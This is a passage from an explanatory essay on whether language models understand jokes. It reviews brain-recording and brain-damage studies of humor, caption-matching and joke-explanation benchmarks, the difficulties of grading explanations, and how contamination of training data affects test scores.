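| Mayerhofer and Schacht, 2015, with incoherent endings included | 21 | Yes, but smaller than for incoherent endings |
| Mayerhofer and Schacht, 2015, without incoherent endings | 24 | Only weakly, near the top of the head |

The two experiments from 2015 used the same jokes, so the presence of nonsense endings may have changed how people read the jokes. Repetition may also have mattered, because each participant read the same text two or three times with different endings. The later signal over the left front of the head was no more dependable. It did not appear in the first experiment, and in the second it appeared only in a 40-millisecond window that Mayerhofer and Schacht picked after looking at the data. They call its reliability "highly questionable". After almost twenty years of such research, it is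 still uncertain how either noticing an incongruity or resolving it shows up in the recordings (Canal, 2019), so a brain recording cannot yet show that a person has got a joke.

The recordings also cast doubt on the order of events in Suls's model, in which the listener first notices the incongruity and then looks for a way to resolve it. In the 2001 experiment, the signals that Coulson and Kutas associated with surprise overlapped in time with the one they associated with frame-shifting. Coulson and colleagues describe another experiment, which used a joke about a man who tries to sniff Coke but gets the ice cubes stuck in his nose. Just after reading "ice cubes", people responded faster to words connected with either the drug or the drink. By the end of the joke, they responded faster only to words connected with the drink. People seem to have both readings in mind for a moment, so they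 may already be resolving the incongruity while they are still registering it.

### Patients who choose the wrong punchline

Patients with brain damage provide better evidence that noticing a surprise and making sense of it are different abilities. In *Surprise but not coherence* (1983), the psychologist Hiram Brownell and his colleagues asked patients with damage to the right hemisphere to choose the correct ending for a joke from four options. The patients were especially drawn to endings that were surprising but did not fit the rest of the joke.

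A later study by Amy Bihrle, Brownell and Howard Gardner, which Coulson and Kutas, in *Frame-shifting*, describe, used jokes and four-frame cartoons. It offered patients four kinds of ending. For the joke about the doctor's wife, they might look like this:

| Kind of ending | Example | Surprising? | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct punchline | "No. Come right in." | Yes | Yes, on the second reading |
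| Straightforward | "No. He'll be back at six." | No | Yes |
| Humorous non sequitur | A custard pie hits the patient in the face. | Yes | No |
| Neutral non sequitur | "No. Copper is a good conductor." | Yes | No |

Patients with damage to either hemisphere did badly, but those with right-hemisphere damage chose non sequiturs, while those with left-hemisphere damage chose straightforward endings. The right-hemisphere patients apparently still knew that a joke should end with a surprise, but they had trouble telling a surprise that makes sense from one that doesn't.

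This trouble also appeared outside jokes. Bihrle and her colleagues gave the patients two sentences about a woman called Sally. In the first, she takes a pen and paper to meet a film star. The second mentions an article about well-known people's views on nuclear power, so Sally is evidently there for an interview. The patients with right-hemisphere damage still thought she wanted an autograph. They did much better when the misleading sentence came second. This suggests that they had difficulty revising an interpretation they had already formed, and that the difficulty showed up with jokes because so many jokes require such a revision.

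The hemispheres do not always differ so clearly. In *Comprehension and appreciation of humorous material following brain damage* (1975), Gardner and other colleagues asked patients to pick the funniest of four cartoons. All the groups of brain-damaged patients did worse than normal, and the overall scores of left-hemisphere and right-hemisphere patients did not differ significantly. The later studies do not necessarily contradict this, since two patients can make opposite kinds of mistake and still get the same score.

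In 1999, Prathiba Shammi and Donald Stuss studied which part of the right hemisphere matters most for humor. According to a summary from May Berenbaum's book *Buzzwords*, reprinted in Langston's *Locating the Funny Bone* (2000), they tested 21 patients with damage to specific parts of the brain and found that damage to the right frontal lobe affected the appreciation of humor most. These patients had trouble choosing punchlines but enjoyed slapstick as much as ever. That makes sense if their problem was with reinterpretation, because slapstick requires very little of it.

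There were only twenty-one patients, and even fewer had damage in any one area. Coulson and Kutas also warn that a damaged brain may reorganize itself and that patients develop ways of compensating, so their mistakes may not show what each area does in a healthy brain. The results do show that a person can lose much of the ability to find a coherent punchline and still recognize that a punchline should be surprising.

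### Comprehension without amusement

Some of Shammi and Stuss's patients did understand jokes. But according to Discover's *The Biology of . . . Humor*, patients with right frontal damage often did not smile or laugh even at jokes they understood. Stuss thought that the right frontal lobe, which connects to many other parts of the brain, combines the inference a joke requires with the emotional reaction to it. The patients may have felt amusement without showing it, and brain damage can also affect facial expressions. But if these patients really were unamused, amusement is not a necessary part of understanding a joke. That would remove one possible objection to P3, the premise that working out what a joke depends on is understanding it.

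In 2001, Vinod Goel and Raymond Dolan looked for the same division in healthy people. The Scientist's *The rewards of a good joke* reports that they scanned the brains of 14 people listening to jokes. The participants rated how funny the jokes were, but the researchers discouraged them from laughing because movement would spoil the scans. Some jokes depended on meaning, such as "What do engineers use for birth control? Their personalities." Others were puns that depended on sound. The two kinds activated different brain areas, as one would expect if people work them out differently. But an area behind the forehead, the medial ventral prefrontal cortex, was involved in amusement at both kinds. Discover adds that Shammi and Stuss's most humorless patients had damage in this area.

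Each study makes the other more convincing. A scan can show that an area is active when people are amused but not that amusement depends on it, and the patient study provides some evidence that it does. However, both studies were small, and this part of the brain also responds to rewards unrelated to humor, so activity there would not by itself show that somebody was amused.

Mayerhofer and Schacht found another possible sign of amusement in pupil size. From about 0.85 seconds after the last word, people's pupils were wider for jokes than for ordinary or incoherent endings. Mental effort also widens the pupils, but the incoherent endings had taken effort too. Pupils tended to be wider for jokes that other people had rated as funnier, with a correlation of 0.43, but pupil size was not reliably related to how predictable or comprehensible the jokes were.

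Comprehension and amusement don't always occur together, but they are not independent. In 2026, Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz published four experiments, with a total of 999 participants from an American university, on whether people find comedy funnier when it is easier to take in (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process*). In one experiment, people found internet memes less funny when the researchers made them dimmer and less colorful without changing their content. Gorenz and Schwarz considered two explanations. Easy processing might make an offensive joke seem more harmless, as the benign violation theory would suggest, or it might help people see how the parts of a joke fit together. Their results mostly supported the second explanation.

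Sascha Topolinski had found something similar in *A processing fluency-account of funniness* (2013). According to Scientific American's *Spoilers Can Make a Joke Funnier*, he used 30 jokes and showed people one word from the punchline of half of them beforehand. People could not guess the punchlines from these words, but they found those 15 jokes funnier than the rest. *That's Punny! A Study of the Impact of Processing Fluency on Humour*, a small study in a student journal, offers some evidence on the other side, as people preferred puns in a less clear font and without a picture. Perhaps a pun can be too easy, but the study changed the font and removed the picture at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered.

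How funny people find a joke depends partly on things unrelated to its point, such as the brightness of the screen, so a funniness rating does not show whether someone understood the joke.

### Applying the results to machines

The researchers in these experiments asked true-or-false questions about the second reading or offered a choice of endings, without relying on people to explain jokes. Anyone can give the same tasks to a language model. If all the wrong endings are dull, a patient or a model can get a perfect score by always picking the most surprising ending, so at least one wrong ending should be as surprising as the punchline.

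Surprise is the easiest part for a language model, because it is trained to assign probabilities to the next word. It can give both "my son" and "my father" a low probability without finding the interpretation in which "my son" makes sense. If it then explains why "my father" is funny, its mistake resembles the one Brownell's patients made.

The cause may be quite different, though. The patients had human brains and once understood jokes normally, while a model has learned from text, including many explanations of jokes. It might state the second reading of a joke correctly and still choose the wrong ending, which would be strange in a person. The human results are a good reason to test a model's abilities separately, but they do not predict which ones will fail together.

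## How well models explain jokes

P1, the premise that the model explains the joke correctly, is the easiest of the four to check, because anyone who gets a joke can judge an explanation of it. One good explanation establishes P1 for one joke, but measuring how often models succeed requires many jokes and a fair way to grade the explanations. Grading has proved the harder of the two.

### Matching captions to cartoons

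Every week the New Yorker prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. Thousands do, the editors pick three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned 14 years of these contests into a test for AI models, using 704 cartoons. A 2023 update added results for GPT-4. The models have to match a caption to its cartoon, choose the funnier of two captions (which is partly a matter of taste), and explain the joke.

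In the matching task, a model gets a cartoon and five captions, only one of which was written for that cartoon. The other four were finalists in other weeks, so they are good jokes about other cartoons. One cartoon shows people with absurdly large mugs, and its caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" To see why this fits, a reader has to notice how big the mugs are and realize how much milk they would take. One wrong caption is about cream cheese, which might tempt a reader who was only looking for a mention of food.

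Each caption appears in the test once as the right answer and four times as a wrong one, so the captions alone don't reveal which answer is right. Hessel and colleagues confirmed this by training a model on the captions without the cartoons. It scored 19.4 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

Some questions are still easier than they look. In another cartoon, four birds sit around a boardroom table, and the caption is "We have to stop eating the seed money." Seed money is cash used to start a company, and birds eat seeds. None of the other four captions mentions anything a bird would eat, so a system that merely connected birds with seeds would choose correctly without knowing anything about business. A correct match is therefore weaker evidence of comprehension than an explanation that gives both meanings, although it has the advantage that nobody has to judge the answer.

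### Seeing the cartoon or reading about it

Many language models could not process images in 2022, so the researchers ran the test in two versions. The model received the picture in one version and a description written by people in the other. Each description covered where the scene takes place, what it shows and what is odd about it, and listed relevant Wikipedia articles. The one for the boardroom cartoon included the sentence "Birds don't have offices."

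A written description helps a model a lot because it states the cartoon's incongruity outright, whereas someone looking at the drawing has to find the incongruity before resolving it. The Wikipedia articles provided with the description can also supply background knowledge. For a cartoon of a monkey at a typewriter, they included an article on the infinite monkey theorem, the idea that a monkey typing at random forever would eventually produce any given text. But a few sentences leave out most of a drawing, and the caption may depend on a detail that the writer thought unimportant, so using a description can also make the test harder.

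Given descriptions of the cartoons and five worked examples, GPT-4 matched 84.5 percent of the captions correctly, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 matched 63.8 percent. Three people who looked at the cartoons themselves scored 94 percent. Because the people saw pictures and the models read descriptions, this comparison doesn't isolate the difference between people and models. Hessel and colleagues were able to measure the effect of the input separately for T5, an older language model from Google. T5 scored 70.8 percent with descriptions written by people but 19 points lower, 51.8 percent, with descriptions generated by an image model, because the generated descriptions contained mistakes about what was in the picture.

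A later experiment also points to vision as a major problem. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to reason about cartoons, then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classify its mistakes. Of the 92 wrong answers on the matching task, Gemini attributed 81 to misreading the picture and none to misunderstanding the wordplay. Smaller versions of the model mistook a Viking at a breakfast table for the Grim Reaper, so a caption offering him marmalade because the blood of his enemies had run out no longer fit. However, each mistake went into only one category, so these results don't show whether the model would have understood the jokes in the cartoons it misread.

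### Explaining the captions

Explaining a joke is a more demanding test than choosing the right caption from five. A model that guesses will choose correctly one time in five, but *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of the field (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), points out that a model is very unlikely to produce a coherent explanation by accident.

Hessel and colleagues needed human explanations to compare with the models'. They tried hiring people online, but the results were unsatisfactory, so one of the researchers wrote all 651, as if to a friend who did not get the joke. The explanations averaged 60 words. Raters then saw a cartoon, its caption and two unlabeled explanations, and chose the better one. Three raters judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers would count a model as successful if the raters showed no preference for the human text.

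GPT-4 did not meet that standard in 2023. It worked from descriptions and was given five sample explanations, but raters preferred the human writer's explanation in 67.7 percent of 130 pairs. It still did much better than GPT-3, for which the figure was 87.8 percent in a similar comparison. In a direct comparison of the two models, raters preferred GPT-4's explanation in 93 percent of pairs.

When all three raters preferred the human text, GPT-4 had usually misread the scene. In one cartoon, a spring sticks out of a barber's chair below a hole in the roof, and the caption is "He'll be back." People normally say this about a dissatisfied customer who will return anyway, but here gravity will bring him back. GPT-4 wrote that the barber, not the customer, had gone through the roof. In another, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan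 of modern architecture." GPT-4 took the hole to be the modern architecture. The first explanation still gets most of the joke, since the barber would also fall back down, but the second misses the point, which is that a cave looks modern to people who live in a hole.

The figure of 67.7 percent also suggests more agreement than there was. All three raters chose the human text in 39 of the 130 pairs and GPT-4's in 8, so they disagreed about the other 83. Suppose each rater had ignored the explanations and tossed a coin weighted two to one in favor of the human. The chance of all three agreeing would be

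(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3

or about 43 pairs out of 130. The real raters agreed on 47. They preferred the human writer on the whole, but they hardly agreed about which of the human explanations were better. In many pairs the two explanations may have been about equally good, and the raters' choice may have come down to taste.

### Four kinds of written joke

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) avoided the problem of pictures by using written jokes, and scored each explanation on its own rather than against another. It used 600 jokes, 150 of each of four kinds. The puns came from an existing research collection and the rest from Reddit.

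| Kind of joke | An example of the kind | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Same-spelling pun | The banker who lost interest | A second meaning of the same word |
| Sound-alike pun | Someone who swallowed food coloring and "dyed a little inside" | Another word with the same sound |
| General Reddit joke | A book club that has been stuck on one book for years is a church | Common knowledge |
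| Topical Reddit joke | Mourners at Stan Lee's funeral should stay after it finishes | Lee's connection with Marvel, whose films have extra scenes after the credits |

The researchers asked eight models to explain every joke in about 100 words, without giving them any examples. They used a large and a small version of four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, and Llama models trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. One of the researchers scored each of the 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy (whether what it said was true) and for completeness (whether it covered everything that mattered). An explanation of the banker joke that only called it a pun on "interest" would be accurate but incomplete. One that gave both meanings of "interest" but added that "banker" sounds like "bunker" would be complete but less accurate. An explanation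 counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both.

None of the eight models reliably explained all four kinds of joke, though GPT-4o did best. Same-spelling puns were the easiest for nearly every model, followed by sound-alike puns, general jokes and topical jokes. Completeness scores were generally lower than accuracy scores, so the models more often left part of a joke unexplained than made something up. In the statistical analysis, the odds of a good explanation were about 5.5 times as high for the larger models as for the smaller ones.

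The difference between large and small models is clearest in a joke about the detergent brand Tide. In 2018, teenagers were daring each other to eat the brand's laundry pods. The joke is that selling pods to teenagers as snacks explains how the company could afford to advertise at the Super Bowl. GPT-4o and the larger versions of Gemini and Llama all identified the craze. GPT-4o Mini wrote that teenagers are messy eaters, which could explain detergent sales but misses the reference to eating pods. The small versions of Gemini and Llama mentioned only that the idea is absurd, which applies equally to many other jokes.

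Loakman and colleagues predicted that topical jokes would be the hardest to explain because they require knowledge of particular people and events. Topical jokes were the hardest, but general Reddit jokes lowered the chance of a good explanation almost as much, with a coefficient of −0.51 compared with −0.57 for topical jokes. Missing knowledge of the news cannot explain why the general jokes were so hard, since they do not require it. But they come in many more forms than puns, so a model cannot always explain them by finding a word with two meanings.

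With sound-alike puns, the models often claimed that two words sounded alike when they didn't. The researchers blame the training data, because written text contains little direct information about pronunciation. Baluja (2025), in *Text Is Not All You Need*, tested a remedy by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash a synthetic recording of each pun along with the text. Another model then compared Gemini's explanations with human ones. For sound-alike puns, the recordings raised the share of comparisons that Gemini won from 47.8 to 51.7 percent. They helped almost as much with same-spelling puns, from 68.9 to 72.6 percent, where pronunciation should make little difference, so the improvement may not have come from supplying the missing sounds.

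The two Llama models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did poorly, and the smaller one came last. Loakman and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have started with a reasonable idea and then abandoned it, since each further step of reasoning added another chance of error. These results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because both were ordinary Llama models with extra training on another model's output.

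### Problems with grading

The main rater, a researcher, spent about 40 hours on the 4,800 explanations, or 30 seconds each to read some 100 words and decide on two scores. Two students independently rated 320 of them. After the researchers converted all the scores to pass or fail, the students agreed with the main rater 80.5 percent of the time. Disagreement over about one explanation in five does not cast doubt on the large gap between big and small models, but it makes small differences between models hard to trust.

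People who read quickly tend to favor explanations that start well. One of the New Yorker cartoons shows schoolchildren walking on the walls and ceiling while a teacher complains that children used to respect the law of gravity. GPT-3's explanation began correctly, with the children breaking a law of physics, but ended with the claim that whether children respect gravity probably depends on the teacher's training. Two of the three raters still preferred it to a correct human explanation, and Hessel and colleagues suspect these raters only skimmed the end. GPT-3's explanations won the majority vote in 16 pairs, and the researchers thought six of those explanations missed the point.

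Human explanations contain mistakes too. In one cartoon a man in boxing gloves sits at a piano, and the caption is "I could have been a conductor." The human writer explained that conducting would be easier than playing in gloves. GPT-3 wrote about Muhammad Ali. Neither explanation mentioned the line from *On the Waterfront* in which Marlon Brando's character, a former boxer, says he could have been a contender. A grader who used the human explanation as an answer key would have marked down a model that identified the reference.

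Two different explanations of a joke can both be reasonable. In one cartoon, a man wears a deep-sea diving suit to a cocktail party, and the caption says that it looked much better in the store. The human-written explanation was that he had bought the suit without noticing what it was. GPT-4's explanation was that the cartoon exaggerated the familiar experience of clothes that look good in the shop and wrong at the party. All three raters preferred GPT-4's explanation, and so did the researchers. But the human explanation is still possible, and the cartoon has no official explanation to settle the question.

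In another of GPT-4's unanimous wins, a man is planting seedlings in his office cubicle, and according to the caption, the third quarter will be delicious. The human writer assumed that "delicious" would normally refer to office gossip, which is a strained reading. GPT-4 recognized the reference to quarterly results but described the man as planting invoices, which are not in the cartoon. The raters' preference for GPT-4's explanation does not make it correct, and P1 requires a correct explanation, not just the better of two.

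Automatic grading has other weaknesses. A common method counts how many words and phrases an explanation shares with a human one, which mostly measures how well the model has picked up the writer's style. By one such measure, GPT-3 scored slightly higher than GPT-4, although the raters overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4.

Researchers can also use another language model to judge explanations. Baluja used GPT-4o, which tends to favor whichever explanation comes first, so he ran every comparison in both orders. He also told it which word was the pun and what the word's two meanings were, so that it would rely less on its own interpretation of the joke. For same-spelling puns, GPT-4o chose Gemini 1.5 Flash's explanations about three times as often as the human ones, excluding ties. This result is hard to compare with the apparently opposite finding of Hessel and colleagues because the jokes, the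 human writers and the judges were all different. Models may well explain simple puns better than people do, or GPT-4o may be biased toward the way other models write. Baluja's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no human raters for the same pairs.

Another approach is to list in advance the points a correct explanation must contain, as *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) does for cartoon captions. Such a rubric gives no credit for style, but its writer still has to decide which reading of the joke is right.

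### Newer models and two human baselines

Most of these results are for models that are now old. GPT-4's score for explanations dates from May 2023, and Loakman and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024. Vural and colleagues provide newer scores for the matching task, but they did not repeat the comparison between human and machine explanations. Their best result came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in April 2025, which scored 83.3 percent when given the cartoons themselves, about the same as GPT-4 had scored with written descriptions.

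BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests, also includes a task based on the caption contest. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* lists a score of 74.4 percent for Google's Gemma 4 31B, whereas the best models scored at most 44.8 percent when the collection was new. These scores cover all the tasks together, so they show that models have become much better at difficult reasoning but not how much they have improved at captions.

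Vural and colleagues also tested people, and their results make the earlier human score look much less secure.

| Who answered | What they had | Correct matches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Description | 84.5% | Hessel and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Description | 74.0% | Vural and colleagues |
| o3 | Cartoon | 83.3% | Vural and colleagues |
| Three people close to the project | Cartoon | 94.0% | Hessel and colleagues |
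| 21 graduate students | Cartoon | 53.0% | Vural and colleagues |
| One professional caption expert | Cartoon | 100% | Vural and colleagues |

The two studies used different selections of cartoons and different prompts, so small differences between their results mean little. That may be why GPT-4 appears to beat the newer DeepSeek-R1. But the two groups of people differ by 41 points, about twice the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As a result, o3 is far better than the students but clearly worse than the people in the earlier study.

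Neither group represents people in general. Two of the three people in the earlier study were among its authors, and the third was familiar with the project. They probably knew the magazine's humor well, and they may have known how the researchers chose the wrong answers. The students were unpaid volunteers from the research group that ran the later study, and each answered only 15 matching questions, so a few obscure cartoons could have lowered their average considerably. Their university is in Istanbul, so many were probably reading American jokes in a second language. The expert, who was also on the research team, had years of experience with the contest and may have remembered some winning captions.

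Vural and colleagues conclude that understanding these cartoons takes long familiarity with them, and that general common sense is not enough. That is plausible, but their experiment can't separate familiarity with the magazine from familiarity with English or with American life. To do so, they would have needed to test other groups, such as Americans who never read the New Yorker.

The human standard for explanations is narrower still, because one person wrote them all. The researchers left out 53 of the 704 captions chosen for explanation because that person did not understand them. GPT-4, by contrast, had to answer every question in the test. People hired online had also written explanations, but the researchers considered them too poor to use. GPT-4 might have beaten those easily, but nobody ran the comparison. The raters' preferences show that in 2023 GPT-4 explained cartoons less well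 than one capable and motivated researcher, who had chosen which jokes to attempt.

"Human level" can therefore mean the level of an expert, of a regular reader of the magazine, or of an intelligent person who has never opened it. For a single joke, P1 does not depend on which of these is meant, because an explanation is right or wrong regardless of how many people could have given it. The baseline matters more when someone treats a low score as proof that a model does not understand humor. The students in Istanbul chose the wrong caption almost half the time, and nobody would conclude from this that they don't understand jokes.

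## Jokes the model may have seen before

A correct explanation satisfies P1 no matter how the model produced it. P2, the premise that the model worked out what the joke depends on, is false if the model repeated an explanation from its training data. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training data contains test items or answers to them. Most joke tests use published jokes, so some contamination is almost certain, but how much it matters depends on what the model has seen.

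### The joke, its explanation, its template and its device

A model may have seen the joke "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest," or an explanation of it. It may have seen other jokes built on the same template, such as the one about old accountants who lose their balance. Or it may have seen only the general device, a phrase with two meanings.

An explanation in the training data weakens P2 most, because the model can then answer correctly from memory. The joke alone weakens it much less, since a joke doesn't explain its own point. Loakman and colleagues rely on this difference. They concede that their models had probably seen most of the 600 test jokes, but argue that explanations are much rarer, because on Reddit somebody has to ask for one and somebody else has to answer, and popular jokes seldom need explaining. They checked some of the jokes and found few ready explanations.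 Their argument is weaker for puns, because the website ExplainTheJoke.com consists mostly of explanations of simple puns. The models also explained puns best, although puns are easier in other ways too.

Jokes that share a template are a harder case. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) studied how RoBERTa, an older language model, represented a standard collection of puns. Even before they trained it to recognize puns, it grouped the "Old … never die" jokes together. A reader who knows the template can predict where the double meaning will come and that one meaning will concern the person's job. The template does not supply the meanings, so a model that has read a hundred such jokes still has to connect bankers with two kinds of interest. But "banker" and "interest" often occur together in ordinary text, and a model could use that association to fill in the rest of a stock explanation.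 People use templates in the same way, and anyone who has heard three of these jokes will expect a pun about plants after "Old gardeners never die".

A model's familiarity with a general comic device, such as the pun, does not undermine the claim that it understands a joke, because nobody could understand puns without having learned that a phrase can have two meanings.

### The 25 jokes that ChatGPT kept telling

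The best-known evidence of recall dates from January 2023, in ChatGPT's first months. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked it for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. They received 1,008 jokes. Removing exact duplicates left 348 responses, and also ignoring opening remarks and differences in formatting left 128. Many of these were the same pun in slightly different words. Just 25 jokes accounted for just over 90 percent of the total, and all 25 were easy to find online in the same wording. Four of them made up about half of the total, including the one about the scarecrow who won an award because he was "outstanding in his field".

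Jentzsch and Kersting's results did not fit their suspicion that ChatGPT was choosing from a fixed list. The scarecrow joke appeared 140 times and one about an alligator in a vest (an "investigator") only five, whereas random choices from a list should have been more even. Some of the rarer jokes were also mixtures. In one existing joke, a man puts his watch in the blender to make time fly, and in another he puts his money in it to make liquid assets. ChatGPT twice combined these remembered jokes into one in which he puts his money in the blender to make time fly, which looks like a joke but has no point.

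Repeating the same jokes does not show a failure to understand them. As Jentzsch and Kersting point out, people mostly tell jokes they have heard. ChatGPT also had no record of its earlier answers, and if a thousand strangers each asked a person for a joke, that person might well tell most of them the same few.

Next, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain each of the 25 jokes, and they judged 23 of the explanations correct. We would expect this success rate from comprehension, but also from recall, because the jokes ChatGPT told most often were probably among those explained most often in its training data. The content of the explanations is more informative. ChatGPT correctly described the chicken that crosses the road as an anti-joke. But when the chicken crossed the playground "to get to the other slide", it said that the joke played on playground slides and the slide in baseball, and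 missed the obvious connection to "the other side". ChatGPT seems to have used a stock explanation for the famous joke and a stock formula about double meanings for the less famous one.

ChatGPT seems to have composed another explanation itself rather than memorized it. In the joke about the tomato that turned red because it saw the salad dressing, the tomato blushes because it has caught the salad getting dressed. ChatGPT wrote that the tomato was embarrassed by a nice-looking salad. Jentzsch and Kersting accepted this, although it misses the reason for the blush. A memorized explanation would probably have got that right.

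ChatGPT also explained jokes that had no point. It invented one about a cookie that went to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized" and explained it as a pun on "categorized", with the cookie trying to fit into a certain mold. That explanation can't have been published before, so ChatGPT wasn't recalling it, but it wasn't showing comprehension either, because the joke had no point to understand. The paper gives this as an example and does not report how often it happened.

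In a final experiment, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT what kind of sentence each joke was. It labeled all 25 originals as jokes. When they rewrote each one as a single statement with the pun intact ("The math book was sad because it had too many problems"), it labeled only 9 as jokes and mentioned possible humor in 4 more. When they kept the question and answer but removed the pun, it still labeled 8 of 19 as jokes. The familiar form apparently mattered about as much as the pun. However, "What kind of sentence is that" sounds like a question about grammar, and ChatGPT often answered it as one, so it may have recognized some of the jokes it seemed to miss.

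Later research suggests that the repetition depended heavily on the request. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A good pun is its own reword*, gave eight models a word with two meanings and asked for a pun on it. To detect copying, they compared each result with a human pun on the same word, ignoring words supplied by the prompt. They treated a pun as original if fewer than half of the distinct words across the two puns appeared in both. The models rarely copied, though they did so slightly more often when the prompt also included other words from the human pun, and larger models copied more than smaller ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses any pun a model copied from outside their collection of human puns.

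### Why cartoon captions are exposed

The New Yorker publishes the finalists in its caption contest every week, and researchers have collected the other entries too. Hessel and colleagues built their tests from two existing collections totaling about 3.5 million different captions. They then released their own 651 explanations and their descriptions of the cartoons, so models trained later may have seen the reference answers as well as the jokes. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* reduces this problem by using new descriptions and rubrics with contest captions from public collections. Even so, people may have explained some of those captions online long before the rubrics were written.

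Companies may also have access to the New Yorker through licensing. Vural and colleagues note that in 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Condé Nast, the magazine's publisher, to display New Yorker content in OpenAI's products. They say this does not imply that OpenAI trained its models on the captions, but they think wider exposure to the magazine's style may have helped models such as o3.

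A model that has seen a joke has not necessarily memorized it. Reviewing earlier research in *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) notes that memorization increases with the size of the model and the number of copies in the training data. The scarecrow joke is on many web pages, but a losing finalist caption from 2009 may be on only a few. A model also can't learn from a long list of entries which drawing a caption belongs to or why it is funny.

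Hessel and colleagues' results give a small hint that GPT-3 was not relying on memory. Difficulty hardly varied with a contest's date, and later contests tended to be slightly easier. Recall should have made older contests easier, because their captions have had more time to spread online. But GPT-3 is an old model, and larger ones may memorize more.

### Ways to detect or avoid contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen the test items is to search its training data for them. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that this often produced false alarms, either because there was no real overlap or because the overlapping text did not reveal the answer. One test had substantial overlap, yet the score on the items without overlap was within half a percent of the score on the whole test. This comparison is fair only if those items are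 as difficult as the others, which the GPT-3 researchers could not confirm. There is good reason to doubt that this holds for jokes, because those that appear nowhere online are likely to be obscure.

Searching for matching text also misses rewordings, and people constantly reword jokes when they retell them. "Why did the bicycle fall over?" and "Why couldn't the bicycle stand up by itself?" both lead to "two-tired". In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded versions of programming test problems in data used to train Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They found at least one for 76 percent of the problems in one test and for every problem in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models at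 all.

A second method compares items from before and after the end of a model's training data. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) did this with weekly word and general-knowledge puzzles, using December 2024 as the cutoff. Models' scores on the older and newer puzzles did not differ significantly (p = 0.129). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight, but the result does not rule out a modest effect of contamination.

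The caption contest is also weekly, so it allows the same comparison, but dates are less reliable for jokes than for puzzles. A joke posted yesterday may be decades old, with a new politician's name in it. A joke about yesterday's news may be new, but a model could fail to explain it because the news isn't in its training data. Researchers also have to turn off web search, which many current models can use.

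The remaining method is to use jokes that have never been published. Zangari and Marcuzzo assembled 128 puns to avoid contamination from older collections, but only some were their own. Others came from memory or from websites, including one about what the buffalo said to his son ("Bison"). The researchers wrote new notes on these puns, but many of the puns already existed. A writer trying to invent a joke may also repeat an old one unknowingly, and once a new joke is published, later models may have seen it.

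Lower scores on new jokes are not necessarily a sign of contamination, either. Zangari and Marcuzzo measured how well models told puns from other sentences, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed puns and false alarms and is given here out of 100. GPT-4o's best score was 93.0 on the standard collection and 86.9 on the new one. RoBERTa, which they had trained on part of the standard collection, fell from 92.5 to 64.0. Familiarity may explain these drops, but the collections also differed in their sentences without puns. Those in the standard collection were mostly proverbs and other kinds of jokes, while those in the new one were rewritten versions of the puns themselves, which are much easier to mistake for puns.

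### What a score means if the model has seen some of the jokes

Even a complete list of what a model had seen would not show how much the exposure raised its score. Singh measured this effect for programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the correct one was arbitrary, so a model could not work it out. Singh trained two versions of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, then compared them on every task. Without the answers, the models were right about 25 percent of the time, the same as guessing. Training on the answers raised this by only 3 to 11 percentage points, although the training data repeated each answer dozens of times. The gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks. The figures depend on the models and training settings, so they do not apply to jokes, but they show that exposure can raise a score without producing near-perfect recall.

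For jokes, a simple calculation shows how much is at stake. The overall score is an average of the score on seen items and the score on unseen items, weighted by how many there are of each:

overall score = (share seen × score on seen) + (share unseen × score on unseen)

Suppose a model scores 80 percent, has seen half the items, and gets 95 percent of those right. The seen items contribute 0.5 × 95, or 47.5 points. The unseen items contribute the other 32.5 points, and since they are half the test, the model's score on them is 32.5 ÷ 0.5, or 65 percent.

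The result depends heavily on two numbers that outsiders usually do not have. The table gives the score on unseen items when the overall score is 80 percent.

| Share of items seen | If the model gets 95% of seen items right | If it gets 85% of seen items right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 75% | 78% |
| 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 75% | 35% | 65% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% |

If a model scores 80 percent overall and has seen a quarter of the items before, its score on the rest is only slightly lower. If it has seen 80 percent of the items and gets 95 percent of those right, its score on the rest is 20 percent, the same as guessing in the caption-matching task, which has five choices. GPT-4 and o3 scored only slightly above 80 percent on that task. Without some idea of how many of the captions these models had seen and how well they did on them, their scores alone don't rule out a large contribution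 from memory.

The calculation can also mislead in either direction. The jokes the model has seen may be famous, easy ones, most of which it might have explained correctly anyway, so the difference between 95 and 65 percent would come partly from difficulty rather than memory. Seeing some items can also help with others. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a reasoning test, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. If a joke test worked the same way, a model that had seen half the captions would do better on the other half too, and 65 percent would overstate its ability with unfamiliar kinds of jokes.

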